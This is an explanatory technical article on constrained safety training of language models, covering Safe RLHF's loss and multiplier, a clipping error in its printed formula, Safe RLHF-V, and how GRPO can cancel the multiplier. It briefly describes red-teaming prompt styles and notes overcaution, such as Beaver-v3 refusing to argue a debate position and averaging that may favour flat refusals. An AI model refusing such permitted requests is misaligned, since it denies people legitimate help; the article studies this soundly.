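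$$L_C=-\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_tA^c_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A^c_t\right)\right]$$

and the reward loss $L_R$ is the same with $A^r_t$ in place of $A^c_t$. Both use $\epsilon=0.1$, half the range that Schulman and colleagues suggested. The full training loss is

$$L=\frac{L_R-\lambda L_C}{1+\lambda}+\gamma L_{\text{sup}}$$

The minus sign before $\lambda L_C$ turns the second term around, so that lowering the total loss raises reward and lowers cost.

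When the ratio $\rho_t$ is 1, as it is at the start of each batch, clipping has no effect and the two advantages combine into $(A^r_t-\lambda A^c_t)/(1+\lambda)$. Suppose a token has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2. At $\lambda=1$ the combined signal is $(1-2)/2=-0.5$, so training makes the token less likely. At $\lambda=0.2$ it is $(1-0.4)/1.2=+0.5$, so training makes the token more likely. The sign changes at $\lambda=0.5$, which is the reward advantage divided by the cost advantage. The multiplier $\lambda$ therefore determines, for each token, whether a gain in helpfulness outweighs the loss in safety.

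Dividing by $1+\lambda$ turns the sum into a weighted average. Without it, a high multiplier would also make the updates very large. At $\lambda=5$, the division changes the signal for this token from −9 to −1.5.

The last term, $L_{\text{sup}}$, is an ordinary supervised loss that keeps the model in practice at following instructions while the rest of the loss pulls it towards the scorers' preferences:

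$$L_{\text{sup}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

The average is over example answers written before training began. Dai and colleagues follow OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe, which mixes in text from the model's original training data. They had no access to LLaMA's training data, so they used the 52,000 instruction examples used to train Alpaca. (The 2023 version omits the logarithm from this loss, and the 2024 version corrects it.) The term is outside the division, so it does not shrink as $\lambda$ rises. Its weight $\gamma$ was 8 in the first round of training, 2 in the second and 1 in the third.

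### Updating the multiplier

After the policy's update, the multiplier takes its turn. Dai and colleagues keep a moving average $\bar C_k$ of the cost model's recent scores, since a single batch would be too noisy, and compare it with the budget $b$:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\left(\bar C_k-b\right)$$

Updating the logarithm of $\lambda$ keeps $\lambda$ above zero without a separate rule, and it makes the step size depend on $\lambda$. With the first round's learning rate, $\alpha=0.01$, and an average cost 2 points over budget, a multiplier of 1 rises to about 1.02. A multiplier of 0.1 rises only to about 0.1002, a change one hundredth as large. A multiplier that has fallen very low therefore rises slowly.

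This average uses only the cost model's raw score and leaves out the KL penalty that is added to the cost when training the policy. This makes sense because the developers want the cost budget to limit harm, not distance from the starting model.

The update also depends on where the cost model places zero. When Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on harmlessness rankings alone, without safety labels, it put only 55.4% of answers on the correct side of zero, barely better than a coin toss. The average of such scores would not be a reliable basis for adjusting the multiplier.

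An outside user of the released code added further safeguards in a training script on Hugging Face. The script averages cost over a window of 128, waits before the first update of $\lambda$, and caps $\lambda$ at 5. Dai and colleagues list no such cap.

### The clip on the cost term

Both versions of the paper print a minimum in the cost term $L_C$, but it should be a maximum. To be cautious, PPO uses the lower of two estimates of how much an update has improved the objective. Lower costs are better, so the cautious estimate of a cost is the higher one.

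Suppose a token makes an answer more harmful than expected, with a cost advantage of 2, and earlier updates on this batch have cut its probability to 0.8 times the old value. The unclipped cost term is $0.8\times2=1.6$ and the clipped one is $0.9\times2=1.8$. The minimum is the unclipped term, which keeps falling as the token's probability falls, so training continues to lower that probability after the clip should have stopped it.

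Suppose instead that the token's probability has risen to 1.3 times the old value. This can happen by accident because all tokens share the same weights, so an update meant for one can move another. The unclipped term is 2.6 and the clipped term is 2.2. The minimum selects 2.2, which stays constant as the probability changes, so the cost term doesn't push the harmful token's probability back down. The printed formula therefore leaves helpful moves unclipped and blocks corrections, the reverse of what PPO's clip is meant to do. A maximum would select 1.8 in the first case, which stops the probability from being pushed too far down, and 2.6 in the second, which lets the cost term lower it again. The formula has the same fault, with the directions reversed, for tokens that make an answer safer than expected.

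Two software libraries for safe reinforcement learning, OmniSafe and FSRL, avoid the problem in different ways. OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian code merges the two advantages into $(A^r_t-\lambda A^c_t)/(1+\lambda)$, then applies PPO's clip once to the result. FSRL clips the reward term and leaves the cost term unclipped. The table compares the options for the earlier token, which has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, with $\lambda=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. It gives the slope of the training objective as the token's ratio changes. A negative slope lowers the token's probability, a positive slope raises it, and a zero slope leaves it unchanged.

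| Form of the loss | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed (minimum for both) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Maximum for cost | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Advantages merged, then clipped (OmniSafe) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only reward clipped (FSRL) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

All four forms agree at a ratio of 1. At 1.3, only the printed form fails to push the ratio back down, because both of its terms are flat there. Merging the advantages gives the behaviour PPO's designers intended, where the push stops once the ratio has moved far enough in the right direction but continues if it has moved the wrong way. Clipping separately with a maximum is also safe, though it pushes the ratio back up from 0.8 towards 0.9, since only the reward term is still active below 0.9.

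At $\lambda=0.2$, where the same token's combined signal is positive, the printed loss works correctly: it stops raising the token's probability at a ratio of 1.1 and pushes it back up from 0.8. For a token that is both helpful and harmful, the fault therefore appears only when cost outweighs reward, which is when the constraint is supposed to make the token less likely.

Dai and colleagues probably ran the merged form, although their paper's formulas suggest the other one. Several of them also wrote OmniSafe, whose PPO-Lagrangian code merges the advantages and divides by $1+\lambda$, as the paper does. The most likely explanation is that they made a mistake when writing up the method, but this is an inference from a related library.

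The results may not depend on which form of the loss was used. In the published settings, each GPU takes 16 prompts at a time and generates two answers to each, for a total of 32. It trains on these in groups of 16, and the weights change only after gradients have accumulated over four groups in the first round, or eight in later rounds. If the trainer goes through each batch once, the policy hardly changes between generating an answer and learning from it. The ratio then stays close to 1, where all the forms agree and clipping has little effect. Dai and colleagues do not give the number of passes, so this is uncertain too. The error matters more for anyone who copies the printed loss into a trainer that reuses each batch many times, as PPO was designed to do.

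### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters. They chose it partly because it had basic chat skills but gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts, so it still had much to learn. Three rounds of training produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round's frozen reference was the model that round started from, so the KL penalty in the second round measured distance from Beaver-v1 rather than Alpaca. Over three rounds, the model could therefore move much further from Alpaca than if Alpaca had remained the reference.

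| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Prompts from red-teaming | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Ranked pairs with two unsafe answers | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Cost budget | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight of the supervised loss | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The budget of −3 in the later rounds requires an average cost well below zero, on the safe side. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues describe the setting behind this budget as a way to "overshoot the constraint".

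Red-teaming supplied new prompts as the original ones became less useful. In the first round, 3,491 of the original prompts were safety questions that the model could not yet handle. By the third, only 942 were, so members of the research team attacked the latest model by hand and added the prompts that worked. These prompts were of four kinds. In the first, the model refused but still gave harmful details. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, for example, Beaver-v1 declined, discussed which weapons would suit which situations, and declined again. The second kind used role-play, and the third asked for the advantages of something bad. The fourth hid the request inside another task, such as writing a Python program that judges from a person's race whether they would make a good government official. Beaver-v1 wrote the program, but Beaver-v3 refused.

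Not every change of this sort is a clear improvement. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 did so and Beaver-v3 declined. Dai and colleagues counted Beaver-v2's answer as a successful attack, but a student preparing for a debate could have asked the same question.

The share of ranked pairs in which both answers were unsafe is a useful sign of progress, because workers produced those labels as part of the normal process. Each round's share measures the model that entered that round. It fell from 44% to 21% after the first round of training and to 6% after the second. The prompts also changed between rounds. Some were made harder on purpose, but the share of ordinary and already solved prompts also grew.

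For the final evaluation, human workers and GPT-4 compared the models' answers in pairs. Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores. In this rating system, which comes from chess, a 400-point lead normally means ten-to-one odds of winning.

| Gain from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 | Human judges | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +364 | +245 |
| Harmlessness | +238 | +268 |

On the usual Elo scale, the scores from human evaluation imply that Beaver-v3 would beat Alpaca about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Workers also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. On the evaluation set, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3.

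These effects are large, and two kinds of judge agree on their direction. But the researchers built the evaluation set themselves, from prompts written for the 14 harm categories, held-out prompts from public datasets and a tenth of the prompts from each round of red-teaming. The model had trained on prompts similar to many of these, so the 2.45% figure is a poor guide to how it would respond to new kinds of attack. Because the set emphasizes risky questions, a refusal that explains the law and suggests where to find support can also score as more helpful than a curt or muddled answer. The helpfulness score can therefore rise without the model getting any better at tasks such as explaining algebra.

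The three-round result does not isolate the effect of the constraint. Between Alpaca and Beaver-v3, the researchers changed the prompts, the scorers, the budget and the reference model, and they added two rounds of red-teaming. They did not run three comparable rounds of ordinary RLHF. Their closest comparison was a model trained with ordinary PPO on single-scale rankings of first-round answers. That model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This supports using separate rankings, two scorers and an adaptive multiplier together, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers tested the constraint more directly by comparing the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights.

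To stop training before the policy began to exploit its scorers' mistakes, Dai and colleagues compared checkpoints from within each run, using their combined scorers and human ratings on a small test set. They fully evaluated only the good checkpoints. They selected checkpoints the same way for the methods they compared with Safe RLHF, which keeps the comparison fair. But because the published scores come from selected checkpoints, they are likely to be somewhat better than those of a run that ends on schedule.

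Safe RLHF needed little computing by the standards of the field. One round of training took 10 to 20 hours on a server with eight A800 processors. The human work took longer, with about two weeks of annotation and another week of quality control per round. Annotation cost about $70,000 in total and the training equipment about $120,000.

All of this evidence dates from 2023 and comes from single-turn conversations with a small model that had little or no earlier safety training. A developer who starts today with a model that already refuses most dangerous requests has much less harm left to remove, and so has more reason to worry about how the constraint affects responses to harmless requests.

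### Extending the method to images

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to models that answer questions about images. A question that looks innocent on its own can be dangerous when it refers to what an image shows. The researchers collected images in 20 categories of harm, used another model to write prompts about them, and gathered separate preferences for helpfulness and safety. They also graded unsafe answers as minor, moderate or severe, because annotators who noticed different parts of an image often disagreed when they could only label an answer safe or unsafe.

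The training loop is nearly the same, apart from a limit on the multiplier. With the ordinary update, Ji and colleagues found that $\lambda$ could grow until the model collapsed. They therefore restricted it to a fixed range:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\min\left(\lambda_{\max},\ \max\left(0,\ \lambda+\alpha(\bar C-b)\right)\right)$$

They call the ceiling $\lambda_{\max}$ a "budget bound", although it limits the multiplier and doesn't change the cost budget $b$. In the training run they plot, $\lambda$ rose quickly to the ceiling, stayed there while the cost fell, then oscillated and finally dropped to zero. While $\lambda$ is at the ceiling, the method trains on a weighted sum with a fixed weight. The ceiling also removes the guarantee of meeting the budget, because training will settle over budget if the best policy within budget needs a multiplier larger than $\lambda_{\max}$.

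The tests covered three models, each with about seven billion parameters, on five benchmarks. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answer was better than the original model's. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Average win rate over five benchmarks | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.7% | 67.1% |

Safe RLHF-V improved both safety and helpfulness for every model on every benchmark. The headline gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness appear to measure how far a win rate rose relative to 50%. For example, LLaVA-1.6's average helpfulness win rate of 67.1% is 34.3% higher than 50%. The safety figure doesn't mean that the model gave a third fewer harmful answers.

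Training for a single goal improved that goal more than Safe RLHF-V did. On the researchers' own benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 reached a safety win rate of 95.7% when PPO trained it on safety alone, compared with 57.9% under Safe RLHF-V. Its safety win rate fell to 23.5% when the researchers trained it only on helpfulness, using direct preference optimization (a method that learns from ranked pairs without a reward model). Safe RLHF-V traded a good deal of possible safety for helpfulness, as a method with a budget is meant to do, and whether it traded too much depends on where the budget was set.

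In another test on Qwen2-VL, Ji and colleagues tried different starting values of $\lambda$. When they kept $\lambda$ fixed, results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. When they let it adapt, win rates on both qualities stayed around 70% from every starting value. Developers who use an adaptive multiplier apparently don't need to tune its starting value, but they do have to set the ceiling.

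The cost model was harder to train than the reward model. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly and the cost model only 54.5%. The cost model needed 15,000 pairs to reach 79.3%, and with 30,000 it still got the sign wrong for about one answer in ten. The win rates may also be biased, because GPT-4o judged them and the researchers appear to have used it to label the training preferences too. A model trained on one judge's preferences will tend to score well with that judge, so human ratings like those for the Beaver models would have been stronger evidence.

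## What changes when answers are compared in groups instead of by a critic?

Safe RLHF relies on critics, but many developers now train without them, using GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a variant of PPO introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to each prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the scores of the others in the group.

### How GRPO computes advantages

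If the $G$ answers to a prompt earn scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, then answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's scores spread around their average. Every token in the answer gets this same advantage, which then goes into PPO's clipped objective. The KL penalty becomes a separate term in the loss and no longer changes the scores.

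Suppose a group consists of the three door-lock answers, with rewards of 2, 1 and −1. Their average is 0.67 and their standard deviation is 1.25, so the advantages are +1.07 for the break-in instructions, +0.27 for the safe partial answer and −1.34 for the refusal. The group average replaces the critic's prediction. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the advantages for all prompts on a common scale, however much the rewards vary within each group.

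*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the critic. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computing. It is also hard to train, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward model scores only the last one. Safe RLHF has two critics, so dropping them would save twice as much. But GRPO assigns credit less precisely, because it can't single out the token that commits the model to a harmful answer.

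GRPO became popular after DeepSeek used it to train the reasoning model R1. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source community has since largely abandoned critics, but its comparison of more than 1,200 training runs found neither method better in general. PPO usually did better when each update used few answers, because its critic reduces noise, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew. On mathematics problems, GRPO matched PPO at 256 answers per update if PPO relied only lightly on its critic. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, GRPO needed about 2,000. These runs had one reward and no constraint, and adding a constraint creates a difficulty that larger batches do not remove.

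### Why the multiplier can cancel out

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, found that GRPO can make the multiplier useless. Suppose a scorer estimates the probability $p$ that an answer gives real help with a harmful request. If the reward is $1-p$ and the cost is $p$, the combined score is

$$r=(1-p)-\lambda p=1-(1+\lambda)p$$

A higher $\lambda$ spreads the scores further apart, which should strengthen the push away from harmful answers. But it increases the standard deviation by the same factor:

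$$A_i=\frac{-(1+\lambda)(p_i-\bar p)}{(1+\lambda)\operatorname{std}(p)}=-\frac{p_i-\bar p}{\operatorname{std}(p)}$$

The factor $1+\lambda$ cancels, so the multiplier never reaches the gradient. A group of two answers shows this in numbers.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the safer answer (p = 0.2) | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Score of the more harmful answer (p = 0.8) | 0.2 | −3.8 |
| Group average | 0.5 | −2.0 |
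| Standard deviation | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Advantages | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |

The gap between the scores is six times as wide at $\lambda=5$, but the advantages are the same. This breaks the feedback that a cost budget relies on. If the average cost is over budget, $\lambda$ rises, but training on harmful prompts does not change, so the cost stays over budget and $\lambda$ keeps rising.

The multiplier cancels exactly here because the reward on a harmful prompt is one minus the cost. In that case, Safe RLHF's division by $1+\lambda$ would also leave the signal from harmful prompts unchanged. But Safe RLHF applies that division to every prompt, so a high multiplier shrinks the signal from harmless prompts and gives safety more relative weight. GRPO divides each group by its own standard deviation, so harmless prompts keep their full signal and raising the multiplier does not shift the balance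 toward safety.

### When reward and cost differ

Most constrained training uses a reward that isn't just the cost turned around. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analysed this more general case. Let $Z^R_i$ and $Z^C_i$ be answer $i$'s reward and cost after each has been standardized on its own, and let $\sigma_R$, $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_S$ be the group's standard deviations for the reward, the cost and the combined score $R-\lambda C$. GRPO's advantage is then

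$$A_i=\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}Z^R_i-\frac{\lambda\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}Z^C_i$$

Because $\sigma_S$ depends on the multiplier $\lambda$ and divides both terms, changing $\lambda$ also changes the weight on the reward. In the door-lock group, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 5 cuts the weight on the standardized reward from 0.88 to 0.11. It also cuts the weight on the standardized cost from 1.76 to 1.10, even though raising $\lambda$ was meant to make cost matter more.

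Dividing all the scores in a group by the same $\sigma_S$ changes how much that group counts relative to other groups, but not which of its answers training favours. As $\lambda$ rises, $\sigma_S$ grows in the groups whose answers differ in cost, so the prompts the constraint targets gain little or no influence relative to the rest.

A very small multiplier can cause the opposite problem by penalizing cost too strongly. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward but differ in cost, then $\sigma_S=\lambda\sigma_C$ and the weight on cost is 1 for any positive $\lambda$, so a multiplier of 0.01 penalizes cost as strongly as a multiplier of 10.

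### Two repairs

Girgis and colleagues standardize the reward and the cost separately and apply the multiplier afterwards:

$$A_i=Z^R_i-\lambda Z^C_i$$

(They also rescale the reward and cost weights to sum to one.) In the two-answer example, the advantages now grow from ±1 at $\lambda=0$ to ±6 at $\lambda=5$. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, independently proposed separate standardization for training with several rewards, but with fixed weights. They noticed that in a group of two, GRPO gives total rewards of 0 and 2 the same advantages as totals of 0 and 1.

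After this repair, the multiplier weighs standard deviations of cost against standard deviations of reward. Cost varies twice as much as reward in the door-lock group, so a multiplier of 1 has the same effect there as 0.5 would have on the raw scores. In a group with a different ratio, the equivalent raw multiplier would also differ. The repair also gives rare violations more weight. If one answer in a group of 16 breaks a rule, its standardized cost is about 3.9, whereas if half of them break it, each violation has a standardized cost of 1. Developers may welcome the extra pressure against rare failures, but a budget on average cost does not require it. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their update does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian.

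The simpler fix is to skip the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this for a different reason, that the division gives too much weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. The unscaled advantage is $r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)$. In the two-answer example, it grows from ±0.3 to ±1.8, the factor of six that the Lagrangian requires.

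However, unscaled advantages can be weak. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with yes-or-no scores, the size of GRPO's update for a prompt is proportional to the group's standard deviation. If the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the update is proportional to its square. When one answer in eight is harmful, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the unscaled update is about a third as large as GRPO's. A multiplier of 2 would make up the difference because it triples the harm signal.

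*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also criticises GRPO's averaging over the tokens in each answer. The averaging gives each token in a short answer more weight than each token in a long one with the same advantage, so it favours short answers among the good ones. In safety training, the shortest good answer is often a flat refusal, so the averaging might encourage refusals over fuller safe replies, though the paper's tests covered only mathematics.

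### Gridworld, driving and arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues first compared GRPO's usual standardization with their own in a simulation where an agent had to cross a 10-by-10 grid to a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. Each kind of violation had a budget of 1%. When the combined score was standardized, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. The agent became too cautious and reached the goal less reliably. With separate standardization, the violation rates rose towards their budgets, which let the agent reach the goal more often.

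The formula suggests why. The agent earns a reward only at the goal, so early in training many groups must have contained only failed attempts that differed in cost. In such groups, even a tiny multiplier has the same effect as a large one. A further test with fixed weights fits this explanation. When Girgis and colleagues standardized the combined score, a weight of just 0.01 on lava was enough to make the agent avoid it almost entirely.

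The driving test used a three-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to plan a car's path. The constraints required the model to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area and travel in the correct direction, each in 99% of scenes. Each scene gets an overall score from 0 to 1, which drops to 0 if the model breaks a hard rule.

| Method | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes | Stayed on drivable area, real scenes |
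|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |
| GRPO, combined score standardized | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| GRPO, standardized separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |

Separate standardization beat the usual kind in both sets of scenes but missed the 99% target for the drivable area. PPO-Lagrangian did slightly better in the synthetic scenes, which test whether the car can recover from a bad starting position. PPO-Lagrangian also caused fewer collisions but made less progress along the route.

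The training curves are more informative than the final scores. When Girgis and colleagues standardized the combined score, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance still fell short of the target. Progress along the route kept improving for a long time, although its weight had fallen almost to zero. When they standardized the scores separately, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps and progress declined, in line with the multipliers.

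The third experiment used grade-school word problems. It rewarded short answers and set constraints on formatting, giving a whole number and being correct. The smallest model had to get 75% of answers right, the middle one 90% and the largest 95%.

| Correct answers on test problems | 1.5B parameters | 3B parameters | 7B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |
| Separate standardization, fixed weights (GDPO) | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
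| Constrained GRPO, combined score standardized | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, standardized separately | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |

Separate standardization with adaptive multipliers was clearly best at the two smaller sizes and practically tied with PPO-Lagrangian at the largest. All the models met their targets on the training problems, but none did on the test problems.

*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) applied much the same method to questions about images, with constraints on the quality of the model's reasoning. The share of answers that contradicted the model's reasoning fell from 24.5% to 1.7%.

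None of these experiments tests language-model safety. Girgis and colleagues also measured costs with exact checks, such as whether a car left the road, while a budget on harmful answers depends on a scorer that can be wrong.

### Four kinds of advantage in a safety test

Han's study does test safety. It trained Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a vision-language model with two billion parameters, for 80 steps on 120 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. At each step, the model wrote four answers to each of eight prompts. An open four-billion-parameter model scored the answers by estimating the probability that each one gave harmful help or refused a harmless request. The rate of harmful help and the rate of refusing harmless requests each had a budget of 10% and a separate multiplier.

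A separate model judged answers to 1,037 adversarial prompts that Han had kept out of training. Some put the harmful request in the image so that the text looked innocent. The original model gave harmful answers to 17.1% of the prompts.

The table compares training without a budget to training with a calibrated budget, for which Han corrected the scorer's probabilities to match the judge's labels. All figures are averages over three runs, except those for batch standardization, which Han ran once.

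| Advantage | Harmful answers, no budget | Harmful answers, calibrated budget |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score standardized within each group (GRPO) | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| Combined score standardized over the whole batch (one run) | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Unscaled | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Reward and cost standardized separately | 8.9% | 4.8% |

With ordinary GRPO, adding a budget did not reduce harm in any of the three runs. The scorer's estimate of harm during training stayed between 15% and 21%, well above the budget, while the harm multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7. This is the broken feedback the derivation predicts. The cancellation is not quite exact in these runs, because the penalty uses corrected probabilities and the reward uses the original ones. But each group's advantages have a fixed overall size, so a larger multiplier can't make them stronger.

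Batch standardization divides the rewards in every group by the same number. A higher harm multiplier raises that number, which mostly weakens the signal from harmless prompts, much as Safe RLHF's division by $1+\lambda$ would with these rewards. The improvement was small and could be due to chance. This does not show that Safe RLHF has the same weakness, because its reward and cost models measure different things and a higher multiplier changes which answers it favours.

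Both repairs worked. Unscaled advantages did worst without a budget, probably because differences between probabilities are small and the KL penalty limited how far the model moved. With a budget, the multiplier could strengthen the signal, and harm fell by more than half. Separate standardization, which is identical to ordinary GRPO when both multipliers are zero, reached the lowest rate of harm. However, in the one run for which Han compares the distances, it also moved the model about twice as far from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 0.048 against 0.024 for unscaled advantages. Some of its lead may therefore come from larger updates. An unscaled run with a smaller KL penalty would help settle this.

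Han did not include PPO-Lagrangian in the comparison. Training used only 32 answers per step, a range in which Wei and colleagues usually found that critics did better, although their tests did not involve safety.

### When every answer is unsafe

Han chose the harmful training prompts from 598 candidates, keeping only those for which four sampled answers included at least one that was harmful and at least one that was not. If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero whatever the value of the multiplier, and the prompt provides no training signal.

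Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, studied what happens without such a selection. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability $q$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both safe and unsafe ones is

$$1-q^G-(1-q)^G$$

For a prompt that the model answers safely 5% of the time, only about a third of groups of eight answers contain both safe and unsafe ones. Nearly all the others are entirely unsafe, so under GRPO the model often learns nothing from the prompts where it most needs to improve. In Chen and colleagues' preliminary test, half of all groups of eight were entirely unsafe.

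Subtracting the average from identical scores gives zero however the scores are combined, so separate standardization does not avoid this problem, although Kancheti and colleagues suggest that it does. An accurate critic would not help much either, because it would predict the same low score that every answer received. Graded scores like Han's leave some signal, but when every answer in a group is unsafe, they only favour the least harmful one.

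Chen and colleagues instead give the model a written safe answer to each harmful prompt and train it to imitate that answer alongside GRPO. They averaged the error rates on three tests of harmful answers and one of needless refusals. For a four-billion-parameter reasoning model, the average was 22.6% before training, 24.9% after ordinary GRPO and 1.7% after their full method. The full method also changed the rewards, dropped the less informative answers from each group and limited the KL penalty to harmless prompts, so the written answers may account for only part of the improvement.

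## How is the cost budget set, and what does it enforce?

Once the multiplier can affect the gradient, how far it rises depends on the cost budget. Dai and colleagues used a budget of 0 in the first round of Safe RLHF and −3 in the second and third. They meant the budget to control the probability of harmful answers, but it does so only indirectly, because it is in the cost model's own units.

### Why a budget of −3 is not a harm rate

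Suppose every harmful answer has a cost of 3 and every safe answer has a cost of −4. A budget of −3 on the average cost then allows one answer in seven to be harmful. If safe answers have a cost of −10 instead, the same budget allows more than half of answers to be harmful. Developers would need to know the typical cost of each kind of answer to convert the budget into a harm rate, and those costs change as the model trains.

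The units also differ between cost models. The Peking University group, which publishes its models on Hugging Face as PKU-Alignment, gives sample scores for an exchange in which the user says hello and the assistant offers to help. The first-round cost model gives this exchange a score of −10.75, while the combined cost model gives it −7.66.

Training settings can change the scale of the cost scores. The penalty on large scores that Dai and colleagues added after the first round pulls every score towards zero. A budget of −3 is harder to meet on a compressed scale, so we can't tell from the budgets alone how much stricter the second round was than the first.

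The budget limits the average cost over whatever prompts the developers train on, so adding prompts that are friendly greetings would lower the average without making any dangerous answer safer. Dai and colleagues changed the mix of prompts every round, so a budget of −3 was not quite the same requirement in the third round as in the second.

Zero is the only cost value with a meaning outside the cost model, because the safety labels place it at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Two later papers keep zero as the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) counts an answer as harmful if its cost is above zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) sets the threshold to 0 "for simplicity", but it defines cost through Bradley–Terry comparisons, which determine only the differences between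 costs. A budget of zero then makes sense only if the true cost function, which the paper assumes to exist, is already zero at the safety boundary.

### Measuring from the starting model

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) explains that one way to avoid relying on zero is to compare the trained model with the starting model. In the door-lock example, adding 5 to all three costs would raise the starting model's average cost from −0.33 to 4.67, and no policy could then meet a budget of 0. A requirement to cut the average cost by at least 1 would stay the same, because the added 5 cancels out. This works even if the shift differs from prompt to prompt, provided both models answer the same prompts. However, a required cut does not specify how much harm can remain.

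Latham and Moharrami's experiment maximizes safety while requiring a minimum level of helpfulness, which reverses the usual roles. They fitted simple reward models for safety and helpfulness to about 74,000 comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF data, and their policy only chose between the two recorded answers to each prompt. The starting policy had an average helpfulness score of −0.89. Always choosing the more helpful answer, as scored by the reward model, would have given about −0.54. They required the policy to close 70% of that gap, which set the threshold at −0.647. The trained policy's helpfulness score was −0.648 on the training data and −0.629 on about 7,000 test comparisons. Its safety score improved from −1.90 to −1.60.

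A share of a gap is useful because it stays the same if all the scores double or shift equally. But both ends of this gap come from the learned helpfulness model, and Latham and Moharrami warn that the threshold is not "an externally calibrated welfare floor". The test scores come from the same learned models, so they show that the method can hit its target but not that people would find the answers more helpful. A minimum for helpfulness also puts no limit on harm. Whether it or a cost budget is more suitable depends on whether developers know the least helpfulness they can accept or the most harm.

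### Budgets as rates

Girgis and colleagues assign an outcome a cost of 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, so the average cost is the share of outcomes that break the rule. The 1% budgets in their gridworld and driving tests therefore allow 1% of outcomes to break it. The same unit works for every constraint, from lava to collisions, but a minor violation uses up as much of the budget as a severe one.

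Han also sets budgets as rates, but uses a scorer's probabilities as the costs. These probabilities distinguish between answers that a yes-or-no cost would treat alike. However, their average equals the true rate only if the scorer is right on average.

### Thresholds read from data

The budgets so far come from a developer's judgement. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for thresholds in training data instead, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Once a policy starts exploiting a reward model's quirks, further gains in score lower real quality. They call the score at which this begins the proxy point and use it as the threshold.

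To find it, Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched a line a person had written. The other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, without a KL penalty, this average first rose and then fell.

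The two rewards were correlated, so the peak for each reward alone was a poor guide for setting thresholds when training on both. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards together. Its highest point was away from the two separate peaks, and thresholds set there worked better.

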